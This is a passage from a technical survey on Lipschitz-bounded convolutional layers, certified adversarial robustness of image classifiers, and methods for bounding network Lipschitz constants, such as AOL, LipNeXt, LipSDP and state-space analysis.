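The original code applies L repeatedly to every image. Boissin and colleagues compute the exponential once, as a single filter, which saves memory. With 12 terms, the exponential of a 3-by-3 filter is a 23-by-23 filter. A zero-padded layer that applies this filter has norm at most 1, up to the truncation error, but it need not be orthogonal, because the input is padded with zeros only once instead of at each application of L.

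### Rescaling each channel

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, give up exact orthogonality for a simpler formula that works for any linear layer. For a matrix P, let G = PᵀP. Their method, AOL, multiplies column i of P by

dᵢ = (Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|)^(−1/2).

If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, then PD has norm at most 1. To see this, write out the squared length of PDx and use the fact that a product ab is at most (a² + b²)/2:

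‖PDx‖² = Σ Gᵢⱼ dᵢxᵢ dⱼxⱼ ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ| (dᵢ²xᵢ² + dⱼ²xⱼ²)/2 = Σ dᵢ²xᵢ² Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| = ‖x‖².

For the block P with rows (3, −1) and (0, 1), G = PᵀP has rows (9, −3) and (−3, 2), so AOL divides the columns of P by √12 and √5. The singular values become 1 and 0.387, whereas dividing the whole block by its norm would give 1 and 0.297. If the columns of P are perpendicular, G is diagonal and AOL makes the layer exactly orthogonal. Prach and Lampert report that training brings the matrices close to this case.

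For a convolution, G comes from convolving the filter with its own flipped copy, and the sum runs over positions as well as channels. The filter (1, 3, −2) gives (−2, −3, 14, −3, −2), whose absolute values add up to 24, so AOL divides the filter by √24, or 4.90. The sum gives a bound that holds at every frequency, so the guarantee holds for every image size, with circular or zero padding. The formula involves no truncated iteration. Hu and colleagues print the exponent on the sum as −1 instead of −1/2, which is unsound because it would turn a single weight of 0.1 into 10.

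AOL's sum is the first step of the self-convolution version of Gram iteration, except that AOL keeps a separate factor for each input channel. Boissin and colleagues build on this in a multi-step variant that repeats the Gram products before summing and then takes the corresponding root. The peak norm M of (1, 3, −2) is 4.37, so ordinary AOL leaves a norm of 0.89, while three steps divide by 4.55 and leave 0.96. But more steps do not always help the small singular values. For the block above, two steps give singular values of 0.992 and 0.349. As the number of steps grows, the factors for channels that influence one another converge to the same value, and the method approaches plain division by the norm.

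The table below compares the guarantees. The stride column gives the strides at which a layer can be orthogonal without rearranging its input. A larger stride never raises a norm above 1.

| Layer | Filter | Circular padding | Zero padding | Stride | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, BRO | Size of image | Orthogonal | Norm ≤ 1 on enlarged image | 1 | Exact |
| LOT | Size of image | Orthogonal | Norm ≤ 1 on enlarged image | 1 | Truncated, never above 1 |
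| BCOP | k by k | Orthogonal | Norm ≤ 1 | 1 | Truncated, never above 1 |
| AOC | k by k | Orthogonal | Norm ≤ 1 | Up to k | Truncated |
| SOC | k by k, applied repeatedly | Orthogonal | Orthogonal | 1 | Truncated, tiny error either way |
| AOL | k by k | Norm ≤ 1 | Norm ≤ 1 | – | Exact |

Two more constructions build the activation function into the layer. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes x − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀσ(Wx + b), where σ is usually ReLU. Its derivative is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. But the program estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration, and an estimate 1% too low allows a constant of 1.04. Over 20 layers, this error could make the certified radius more than twice as large as it should be. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) avoids this problem by using AOL's factors instead of an estimated norm.

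### Shifts in place of learned filters

LipNeXt, a network by Hu and colleagues, shifts some channels one pixel to the left, right, up or down and leaves the rest in place. A trained orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift, and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards. Another orthogonal matrix and an activation function follow. Every linear step preserves length, because the matrices are orthogonal and shifts with wrap-around only reorder the entries.

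The shift between R and Rᵀ is mathematically a convolution, although Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free. The layer's frequency block is RᵀER, where E is diagonal and its entries are 1 or factors such as e^{iθ}. With two groups of channels, one shifted and one not, this block equals BCOP's P + (I − P)e^{iθ}. LipNeXt avoids having to build larger filters from such pieces and run them.

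It trains R by manifold optimization, multiplying it at each step by an approximate exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A. For the smallest steps the program uses I + A + A²/2, which stretches some vectors by at most 2 parts in 10 million. It replaces R with the nearest orthogonal matrix after every epoch to stop such errors from accumulating.

At first, shifts that filled the gaps with zeros gave better accuracy than wrap-around shifts. Hu and colleagues suspected that the network was using the zeros to locate the borders. They added a trained number to each pixel position to supply that information directly, and wrap-around shifts then did better.

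### Certified accuracy

Hu and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results for models trained without computer-generated images. All figures except the number of weights are percentages. "Clean" is accuracy on unaltered images, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at the stated radius.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
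| SOC-20 | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT-20 | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL XL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Large | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL and SLL certify the most images at radius 108/255 but have the lowest clean accuracy. This probably reflects the training objective more than the layers, because training for larger margins raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

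The results in the table also depend on network size, training time and loss function, not only on the layer. Prach and colleagues tried to separate these effects in 2024, before BRO and LipNeXt existed. They trained BCOP, Cayley, SOC, AOL, LOT, CPL and SLL layers in the same convolutional network with the same loss and optimizer, at four sizes and on four datasets. For each method they chose the settings that gave the highest certified accuracy at 36/255. Every network got the same time on one graphics card (2, 10 or 24 hours) instead of the same number of epochs, so a slow layer saw fewer images. In training, SOC takes about as much computation as five ordinary convolutions, and CPL about as much as two. For the other methods, the computation needed to prepare the weights grows with the cube of the number of channels. Brau and colleagues do not name a best method, since the choice depends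 on memory, computing time and the radius that matters.

In later results from Lai and co-authors, reprinted by Hu and colleagues, the choice of layer seems to matter less than the training. With generated images added to the training set, seven methods reached certified accuracies between 76.4% (LOT) and 78.3% (BRO) at a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10. Cayley layers reached 77.7%, 16 points more than in the table above, in a network about three times as large. One of the seven methods, which only penalizes large norms during training, reached 78.1%. A LipNeXt with 512 million weights reached 81.7% at that radius and 55.8% at 108/255. Extra data has diminishing returns, though. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

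On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the same LipNeXt certified 55.2% of images at 36/255, compared with 49.1% for BRO.

On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, certified accuracy is much lower. At a radius of 36/255, BRONet with 86 million weights certified 37.6% of images, or 40.7% with generated training images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without generated images but used 2 billion weights. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt of the same size certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million weights. Their clean accuracies were 41.0% and 18.8%, respectively.

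### Object detection

Lébé and colleagues applied similar layers to SSD, a network that finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. Their LipSSD uses AOC for its one dilated convolution. For the others, it orthogonalizes the rearranged filter matrix, then shrinks the layer to bring its norm down to 1, because overlapping patches can leave the norm above 1. They kept one max-pooling layer that takes the largest value in each of its overlapping 3-by-3 windows. Its Lipschitz constant can be 3, because a single pixel can appear in nine outputs.

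LipSSD gives no certificates because the part that predicts box positions has no norm limit, and a final step discards overlapping boxes by rules that a Lipschitz constant does not capture. Lébé and colleagues instead measured how well the detector withstands known attacks. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough.

On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs, one attack was designed to make the detectors miss objects, using a perturbation of length at most 3. Spread evenly over a 300-by-300 colour image, a perturbation of length 3 changes each number by about 1.5 steps out of 255. The attack reduced the ordinary detector's score from 78.7 to 2.2 and LipSSD's from 56.6 to 37.4. On unaltered images, LipSSD scored 22 points lower than the ordinary detector. That gap was only 3 points on KITTI, a set of street scenes, where an attack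 of length 1 on the box positions left the ordinary detector at 27.5 and LipSSD at 70.4.

Lébé and colleagues also combined adversarial training with a less tightly constrained version of LipSSD. At a perturbation length of 5, it did slightly worse than an adversarially trained ordinary detector on the two attacks used in training, but better on the four others. On one of those four, which changes the labels of objects, it scored 53.7 and the ordinary detector scored 38.4.

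### Errors in published code

A bug in the code can give a layer the wrong norm even when its formula guarantees a norm of 1, so Boissin and colleagues test every layer in their library. For a linear layer on an 8-by-8 image, they build the full unrolled matrix with the layer's actual padding and stride and compute its singular values. For a nonlinear layer, they compute the matrix of derivatives at sampled inputs and check that its norm does not exceed 1.

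These tests exposed an error in the original code for HouseHolder, an activation function that Singla and Feizi designed to preserve length. The code omitted a factor of 1/√2, so the function's Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the true constant could be up to 32 times the assumed one, which would make the certified radius up to 32 times too large. Boissin and colleagues report critical errors in existing implementations but describe only this one.

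Passing the tests does not prove that a layer meets its norm bound. The derivative of a nonlinear layer may be larger at inputs the tests did not sample. With zero padding, a layer's norm can grow with the size of the image, so a test at 8 by 8 may miss a norm that is too large at 224 by 224. The library also computes upper bounds that work at larger sizes. The tests accept errors in the singular values of 10⁻⁴ for most methods and up to 0.005 for some. If 20 layers each had a norm of 1.005, the product would be about 1.10, and a certificate that assumed a norm of 1 would overstate the radius by about 10%.

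## From layer bounds to a certificate for the whole network

If every layer has a norm of at most 1, the product of the layer norms is also at most 1. In an ordinary network, the product depends on the norms that training produced, and it can be very large even if every norm is computed exactly.

### Multiplying exact norms through ResNet18

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* lists the exact norm of every convolution in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, at the layer's actual stride. After the first convolution, the network has eight residual blocks. Each block sends its input through two convolutions and, separately, through a skip path, then adds the two outputs. If the two convolutions have norms a and b and the skip path has norm s, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most ab + s. In five blocks the skip path copies the input, so s is 1. In the other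 three the skip path is a 1-by-1 convolution.

| Part | Convolutions | Skip path | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 8.20 | – | 8.2 |
| Block 1 | 5.99, 5.30 | 1 | 32.7 |
| Block 2 | 6.95, 3.80 | 1 | 27.4 |
| Block 3 | 2.80, 5.69 | 1.91 | 17.8 |
| Block 4 | 4.38, 4.86 | 1 | 22.3 |
| Block 5 | 3.95, 6.45 | 1.22 | 26.7 |
| Block 6 | 6.23, 7.53 | 1 | 47.9 |
| Block 7 | 5.53, 8.38 | 2.05 | 48.4 |
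| Block 8 | 16.26, 6.80 | 1 | 111.6 |

The product of the last column is 2.02 × 10¹³. With this constant, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³. Certifying an image at 36/255, the smallest of the usual test radii, would take a margin of about 4 trillion.

The calculation leaves out max pooling, the final dense layer and batch normalization, so 2.02 × 10¹³ covers only the convolutions and skip paths and is not a Lipschitz bound for the complete ResNet18. The max-pooling layer after the first convolution can double the length of the difference between two of its inputs, because its 3-by-3 windows are two pixels apart and one pixel can appear in four of them. The dense layer contributes another factor to the bound. After training, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a fixed factor, and folding these factors into the filters could change every norm in the table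 considerably, in either direction.

The same calculation gives 2.7 × 10¹⁴ with the tensor-norm bounds and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ with the Fantastic Four bounds. Exact norms therefore give a radius 13 times as large as the tensor-norm bounds do and 780 times as large as the Fantastic Four bounds do, but all three radii are negligible.

### Why the product is too high

The directions that successive layers stretch most need not line up, and a small example shows how much this can matter. Let the running example's filter (−1, 1, −1) be followed by the filter (1, 1, 1), which adds each number to its two neighbours. On four points with circular padding, the frequency responses are:

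| | θ = 0 | θ = π/2 | θ = π | θ = 3π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both in turn | −3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |

Each of the two layers has norm 3, so the product rule bounds the norm of their composition by 9. But each layer preserves the length of the wave that the other triples, and the composition's actual norm is 3.

If a stack of stride-1 layers uses circular padding and has no activation functions, multiplying the layers' blocks at each frequency and taking the largest norm among the products gives the exact norm of the stack. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that the singular vectors of such a stack can be chosen as single waves, with a separate amplitude in each input channel. They extended the result to a stack with a skip path.

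The shortcut fails when there is a ReLU between the layers, because ReLU turns one wave into several. The first layer turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (3, −3, 3, −3), and ReLU turns that into (3, 0, 3, 0), which is the sum of a constant 1.5 and 1.5 times the alternating wave. The second layer triples the constant part and flips the sign of the alternating part. The output is (3, 6, 3, 6), which is 4.74 times as long as the input, so a certificate that used the joint norm of 3 for this network would be false.

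The exact Lipschitz constant of this small network is 5. As long as the same hidden units stay positive, the network is linear with matrix GDF, where F and G are the two circulant matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that ReLU lets through and a 0 for each unit it blocks. The four hidden units have 16 possible patterns of 1s and 0s, all of which can occur because F is invertible. The norm of GDF is largest when ReLU lets every other unit through. For example, the input (1, −2, 1, −2) becomes (5, 10, 5, 10), which is five times as long. A layer with 65,536 units has too many patterns to check them all.

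The product of the layer norms can exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant by any amount. Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and still have a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, a network could multiply a number by 1,000, apply ReLU, multiply by −1,000 and apply ReLU again. The last ReLU never receives a positive number, so the output is always zero, although the product of the norms is a million.

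### Attacks with a single wave

Activation functions mix the waves, so the linear theory might describe real networks poorly. Tsuzuku and Sato's single-wave attack tests this. They chose the wave by trying every frequency on one batch of images and keeping the most disruptive one, which requires only the network's predicted labels, not its weights or scores.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used one frequency chosen for each network and changed each input value by at most 10/255. The ImageNet experiments used a single frequency for all four networks. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed, with random noise of the same maximum size for comparison.

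| Data | Network | Random noise | Single wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 8.1 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 6.8 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5.4 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 8.2 | 34.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 8.5 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 11.5 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 9.5 | 36.8 |

Changing a single pixel by the full range of values had almost no effect. Dense networks trained on the same small images were mostly not especially sensitive to any frequency, which suggests that the sensitivity comes from the convolutions rather than the images. On ImageNet, the most disruptive waves had middle frequencies. Neighbouring frequencies had similar effects, as expected from small filters, whose frequency response changes slowly.

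The pattern has exceptions. On handwritten digits, a wave of up to 30/255 changed at most 0.4% of the predictions of three networks. It changed 90.2% of the predictions of the fourth, a WideResNet, but random noise also changed 55.8% of that network's predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max-pooling, which their theory does not cover, made LeNet and DenseNet more robust than the other networks.

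The waves therefore remain important directions in many trained networks, despite the ReLUs. But the experiment doesn't measure how loose the product of the norms is. A wave with a peak of 10/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, roughly ten times the smallest commonly used certified radius.

### Norms for the largest change to any number

Attacks like these limit how much any single input number can change, rather than the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The relevant layer norm is then the ℓ∞ norm of the unrolled matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If each input number changes by at most ε, each output number changes by at most ε times this norm. In the running example, every row of the circulant matrix contains 1, −1 and −1, so the norm is 3.

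Unlike the spectral norm, this norm requires no Fourier transform or iteration. Each row contains the weights of one output channel. Liang and Huang show that the exact norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one output channel. The result holds for any stride and with zero padding, provided the filter fits somewhere inside the image without touching the padding. For example, on three points with zero padding, the middle row of the running example is still (−1, 1, −1).

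The largest absolute column sum, or ℓ1 norm, limits the sum of the absolute changes. It depends on the stride because the filter may multiply an input number by only some of its weights. In the running example with stride 2, the filter multiplies even-numbered points by the weight 1 and odd-numbered points by both weights of −1, so the ℓ1 norm is 2, while the ℓ∞ norm remains 3. Liang and Huang's formula groups the weights whose positions differ by multiples of the stride, adds the absolute values in each group, and takes the largest sum.

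In their timing test, they ran each method 100 times on a layer with 3-by-3 filters, 256 input channels and 512 output channels. Computing the ℓ∞ norm took 0.009 seconds in total and the ℓ1 norm took 0.012 seconds. Power iteration for the spectral norm took 59 seconds, and the Fourier method of Sedghi and co-authors took 490 seconds.

The spectral norm is at most the square root of the product of these two norms. For the running example, this bound is 3 at stride 1, which is exact on four points, and √6 (about 2.45) at stride 2, where the true value is √5. Liang and Huang treat the norms as interchangeable because each is at most a fixed factor times the others. But that factor can be as large as the square root of the number of rows or columns. For a layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image, this is 256, which is too large for one norm to replace another in a certificate.

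The ℓ∞ norms of the layers multiply just as spectral norms do. If their product is L and each input value changes by at most ε, the top class's score can fall by at most Lε and another class's score can rise by at most Lε. The predicted class therefore stays the same as long as ε is below M/(2L), where M is the margin.

This product is often even looser than the Euclidean one. For 64 input and output channels and random Gaussian 3-by-3 filters, the largest row sum is about 490, ten times the spectral norm of 49. The factor of ten recurs at every such layer. Converting a maximum change into a Euclidean length introduces a factor of √3,072, or about 55, for a CIFAR-10 image, but only once. For a deep network, spectral norms may therefore give a larger certified maximum change than ℓ∞ norms.

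A radius that limits the change to each input number is easy to confuse with one that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Liang and Huang attacked a published network of BCOP layers, which preserve Euclidean length, by changing each number by up to 8/255. The network's accuracy was 8.4%, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. This result doesn't contradict the network's certificates, because a change of 8/255 to every number has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than twelve times the smallest usual certified radius.

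### Following one image through the network

A Lipschitz constant applies to all images at once. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, also list bound propagation as a way to certify a network. This method tracks a set of possible inputs around one image through the layers, so it can account for which ReLUs are active near that image.

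The simplest version records an interval for every number. If c is the vector of interval centres and r is the vector of half-widths, then after a layer Wx + b the centres are Wc + b and the half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A program can compute both without storing either matrix by running the layer once on c, and once on r with the absolute values of the filter weights and no bias. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

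In the two-layer network above, an input of −1 at all four points makes the first layer return 1 everywhere. If each input can change by up to ε, each first-layer output can change by up to 3ε, and the next layer's intervals have half-width 9ε. The true half-width is 3ε when ε is below 1/3, because every ReLU then stays active and, after terms cancel, each output equals the negative of the input at its own position minus twice the input at the opposite position. Interval bounds do not capture this cancellation because they allow the hidden values to vary independently.

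Linear bound propagation preserves the cancellation by bounding each output with a weighted sum of the inputs. It starts at an output and traces its weights backwards by multiplying by Wᵀ, which is the same as running the transposed layer. If a ReLU's input z is always positive, the weights pass through unchanged. If z can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the method bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower one can be 0 or z. In the example, no ReLU's input changes sign, so the method finds the exact half-width of 3ε.

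The extra precision takes more computation. The lines for a hidden unit depend on l and u, so the method has to bound every uncertain unit in every layer before it reaches the output. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image can need 65,536 backward traces, and the program must repeat this for each new image. Diagonalizing W doesn't help, because ReLU and the intervals act on single positions, while each wave extends over all of them.

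### Bounding several layers at once

LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and co-authors introduced in 2019, bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network without reference to a particular image. The product rule uses only one fact about ReLU, that the change Δh in its output is never larger than the change Δz in its input. But ReLU also never reverses the direction of a change, so Δh always lies between 0 and Δz. It follows that

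Δh · (Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

The sigmoid and tanh functions satisfy the same inequality.

Consider a network with one hidden layer, F before the ReLU and G after it. LipSDP looks for a number λᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit and the smallest γ such that

‖Δx‖² − 2 Σ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ ‖GΔh‖²/γ, where Δz = FΔx,

for all vectors Δx and Δh. For changes that ReLU can produce, the sum is never negative. The left side is then at most ‖Δx‖², so ‖GΔh‖² ≤ γ‖Δx‖² and the Lipschitz constant is at most √γ. The condition amounts to requiring that one large symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and finding the smallest γ is a standard type of optimization problem called a semidefinite program.

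In the two-layer example, all four λᵢ can be equal. The condition then splits by frequency. If f and g are the two layers' responses at some frequency, it requires

γ ≥ g²/(2λ − λ²f²).

With λ = 0.2, this gives γ ≥ 25 at frequencies 0 and π and γ ≥ 2.8 at the other two. The smallest γ that works at all four is 25, so the Lipschitz bound is √25 = 5. This is the network's exact Lipschitz constant, while the product rule gave 9. LipSDP is not exact in general, but its bound is never above the product of the spectral norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) verifies this by giving values of λ for which the condition reduces to the product rule.

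For deep convolutional networks, the difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has one row for every input number, hidden unit and output. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with two hidden layers of 64 channels at full resolution, the matrix has 134,154 rows and 131,072 unknown λᵢ. Storing it in full in double precision would take 144 GB. Most entries are zero, but the problem is still very large for a semidefinite solver.

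If every layer is a stride-1 convolution with circular padding, shifting a valid set of λᵢ around the circle gives another valid set with the same γ, and so does averaging all the shifted sets. One λ per channel is therefore enough, and the large condition splits into a small one for each frequency block. For zero padding, we can use a slightly larger circle and give the extra positions an activation function that always returns zero. This function also satisfies the inequality above, so the bound for the larger circle covers the zero-padded network. Changes of resolution and dense layers in the middle of a network need additional treatment.

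### Faster joint bounds

Another way to reduce the work is to choose the λᵢ by a formula. ECLipsE-Fast, a method from 2024, goes through the network layer by layer and gives all units in a layer the same λ. For the first layer, λ is 1 divided by the square of the layer's spectral norm. In later layers, λ also depends on the preceding layers. In the two-layer example, λ is 1/9 and the bound is 6.55, between the product bound of 9 and LipSDP's 5.

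Syed and Hu show that multiplying each λ by any number c between 0 and 2 still gives a valid bound, provided that the later steps use the new value. In the example, c = 1.8 gives λ = 0.2 and recovers the bound of 5. They also propose several other formulas, one of which replaces the spectral norm with absolute row sums. No formula is always best, but every result is an upper bound, so a program can compute several and keep the smallest. In their experiments, these bounds consistently improved on ECLipsE-Fast across various architectures.

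The freedom to choose c also makes the method more tolerant of the underestimates that power iteration can produce. Underestimating the norm in an intermediate step has the same effect as raising c, which is harmless as long as the estimate is more than half the true value, whereas any underestimate in the product rule can make the bound unsound. The method's last step still needs a sound upper bound on a norm, and the other calculations must also be accurate.

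ECLipsE, a slower variant of ECLipsE-Fast, solves a small semidefinite program for each layer. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which studies networks that control physical systems, uses such methods because LipSDP's matrix grows with network depth. ECLipsE keeps a constant number of matrices per layer in memory, so its memory use does not grow with depth. For a convolution, though, each matrix can still be as large as the unrolled layer.

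### Convolutions as systems with a short memory

Control engineers avoid the unrolled matrix by describing a convolution as a system that reads its input one position at a time. The system remembers only the inputs that the filter still needs. For the filter (−1, 1, −1), let a and b be the last two inputs and u the new one. The output is

y = −a + b − u,

after which the memory changes from (a, b) to (b, u). In this state-space form, as *LipKernel* (2024) explains, all the filter weights appear in the formula for the output, while the rule for the memory only shifts the inputs along.

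A bound on the layer's norm now follows from a single position. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, y² ≤ 3(a² + b² + u²). Define the stored energy as V = 3a² + 6b², which becomes 3b² + 6u² after the step. The inequality can then be rewritten as

y² ≤ 9u² + V(before) − V(after).

When we add this up over all positions, all the energies cancel except the first and the last. The first is zero because the memory starts at zero, and the last cannot be negative, so the total of y² is at most 9 times the total of u². This means the norm is at most 3 for an input of any length with zero padding. This bound equals the peak M of the filter's frequency response, although the proof does not use waves.

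*Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) combines such descriptions with the inequalities that LipSDP uses for activation functions, whereas earlier methods unrolled each convolution into a Toeplitz matrix. For a filter of width k, the memory holds (k − 1) · c_in numbers, regardless of the signal's length. With width 3 and 64 input channels, that is 128 numbers. The solver searches for the energy function and the λᵢ together.

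For images, the model needs two memories because the filter moves in two directions. One memory passes information along each row, and the other passes it from row to row. This is called a Roesser model. *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers* (2024) derives compact Roesser models for a general class of convolutional layers. In two dimensions, restricting the energy to one term per memory can make the bound higher than M.

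Pauli and colleagues use these models to bound whole networks. They treat the layers as successive steps of a changing system, which splits one large condition into a sequence of smaller ones. Their method also covers strided convolutions, pooling, residual layers and GroupSort activation functions, which sort numbers within groups. For networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they report that the method gives bounds significantly lower than the product of spectral norms and scales better than earlier semidefinite methods.

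### Retraining the network or analysing it more closely

A better bound does not make an ordinary network more robust. In the earlier example from Brau and colleagues, the class boundary of a ResNet-56 lay within about 0.07 of a photograph, so no method can certify that photograph at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) without retraining the network.

If every layer of a network has norm at most 1, the product of the layer bounds is hard to improve on, because a joint analysis can give a tighter bound only if the network's true Lipschitz constant is below 1. This constraint lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the certificates can still be smaller than the true distance to the class boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that, for two classes, the certificate equals this distance only if the difference between the class scores changes at the maximum permitted rate on the way to the boundary.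 Some recent classifiers are designed to have this property.

Adversarially trained networks are harder to certify because they may be robust without having small norms. Liang and Huang compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, and found that the layers of the robust networks had similar or larger ℓ∞ norms. They also proved that, if the classes are far enough apart, a network can be perfectly robust on the data and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. Such a network may be steep only where there are no images. LipSDP cannot certify it any better than the product of layer bounds can, because both bound the steepest change anywhere in the input space. Bound propagation and exact verification may succeed because they consider only inputs near one image.

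Liang and Huang also found that reducing layer norms did not reliably make ordinary networks harder to attack. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and allowed attacks to change each input value by up to 1/255. Without a limit on the norms, accuracy under attack was 37.0%. Clipping the singular values at 1.5 raised it to 43.2%, but clipping them at 0.5 lowered it to 35.2%. A strong penalty on the ℓ∞ norms lowered it to 20.0%. They conclude that small norms may be neither necessary nor effective for robustness. However, their experiments measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, and excluded networks designed around norm-preserving layers and activations.

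Joint bounds are most useful when the network is fixed and fairly small. For a network that controls a machine, for example, a Lipschitz bound can help prove that the whole system is stable, and retraining would mean testing the controller again. Joint bounds can also guide the design of new networks. *LipKernel* uses the state-space conditions to parameterize the filters directly, so the trained network satisfies a chosen Lipschitz bound and its layers still run as ordinary convolutions.
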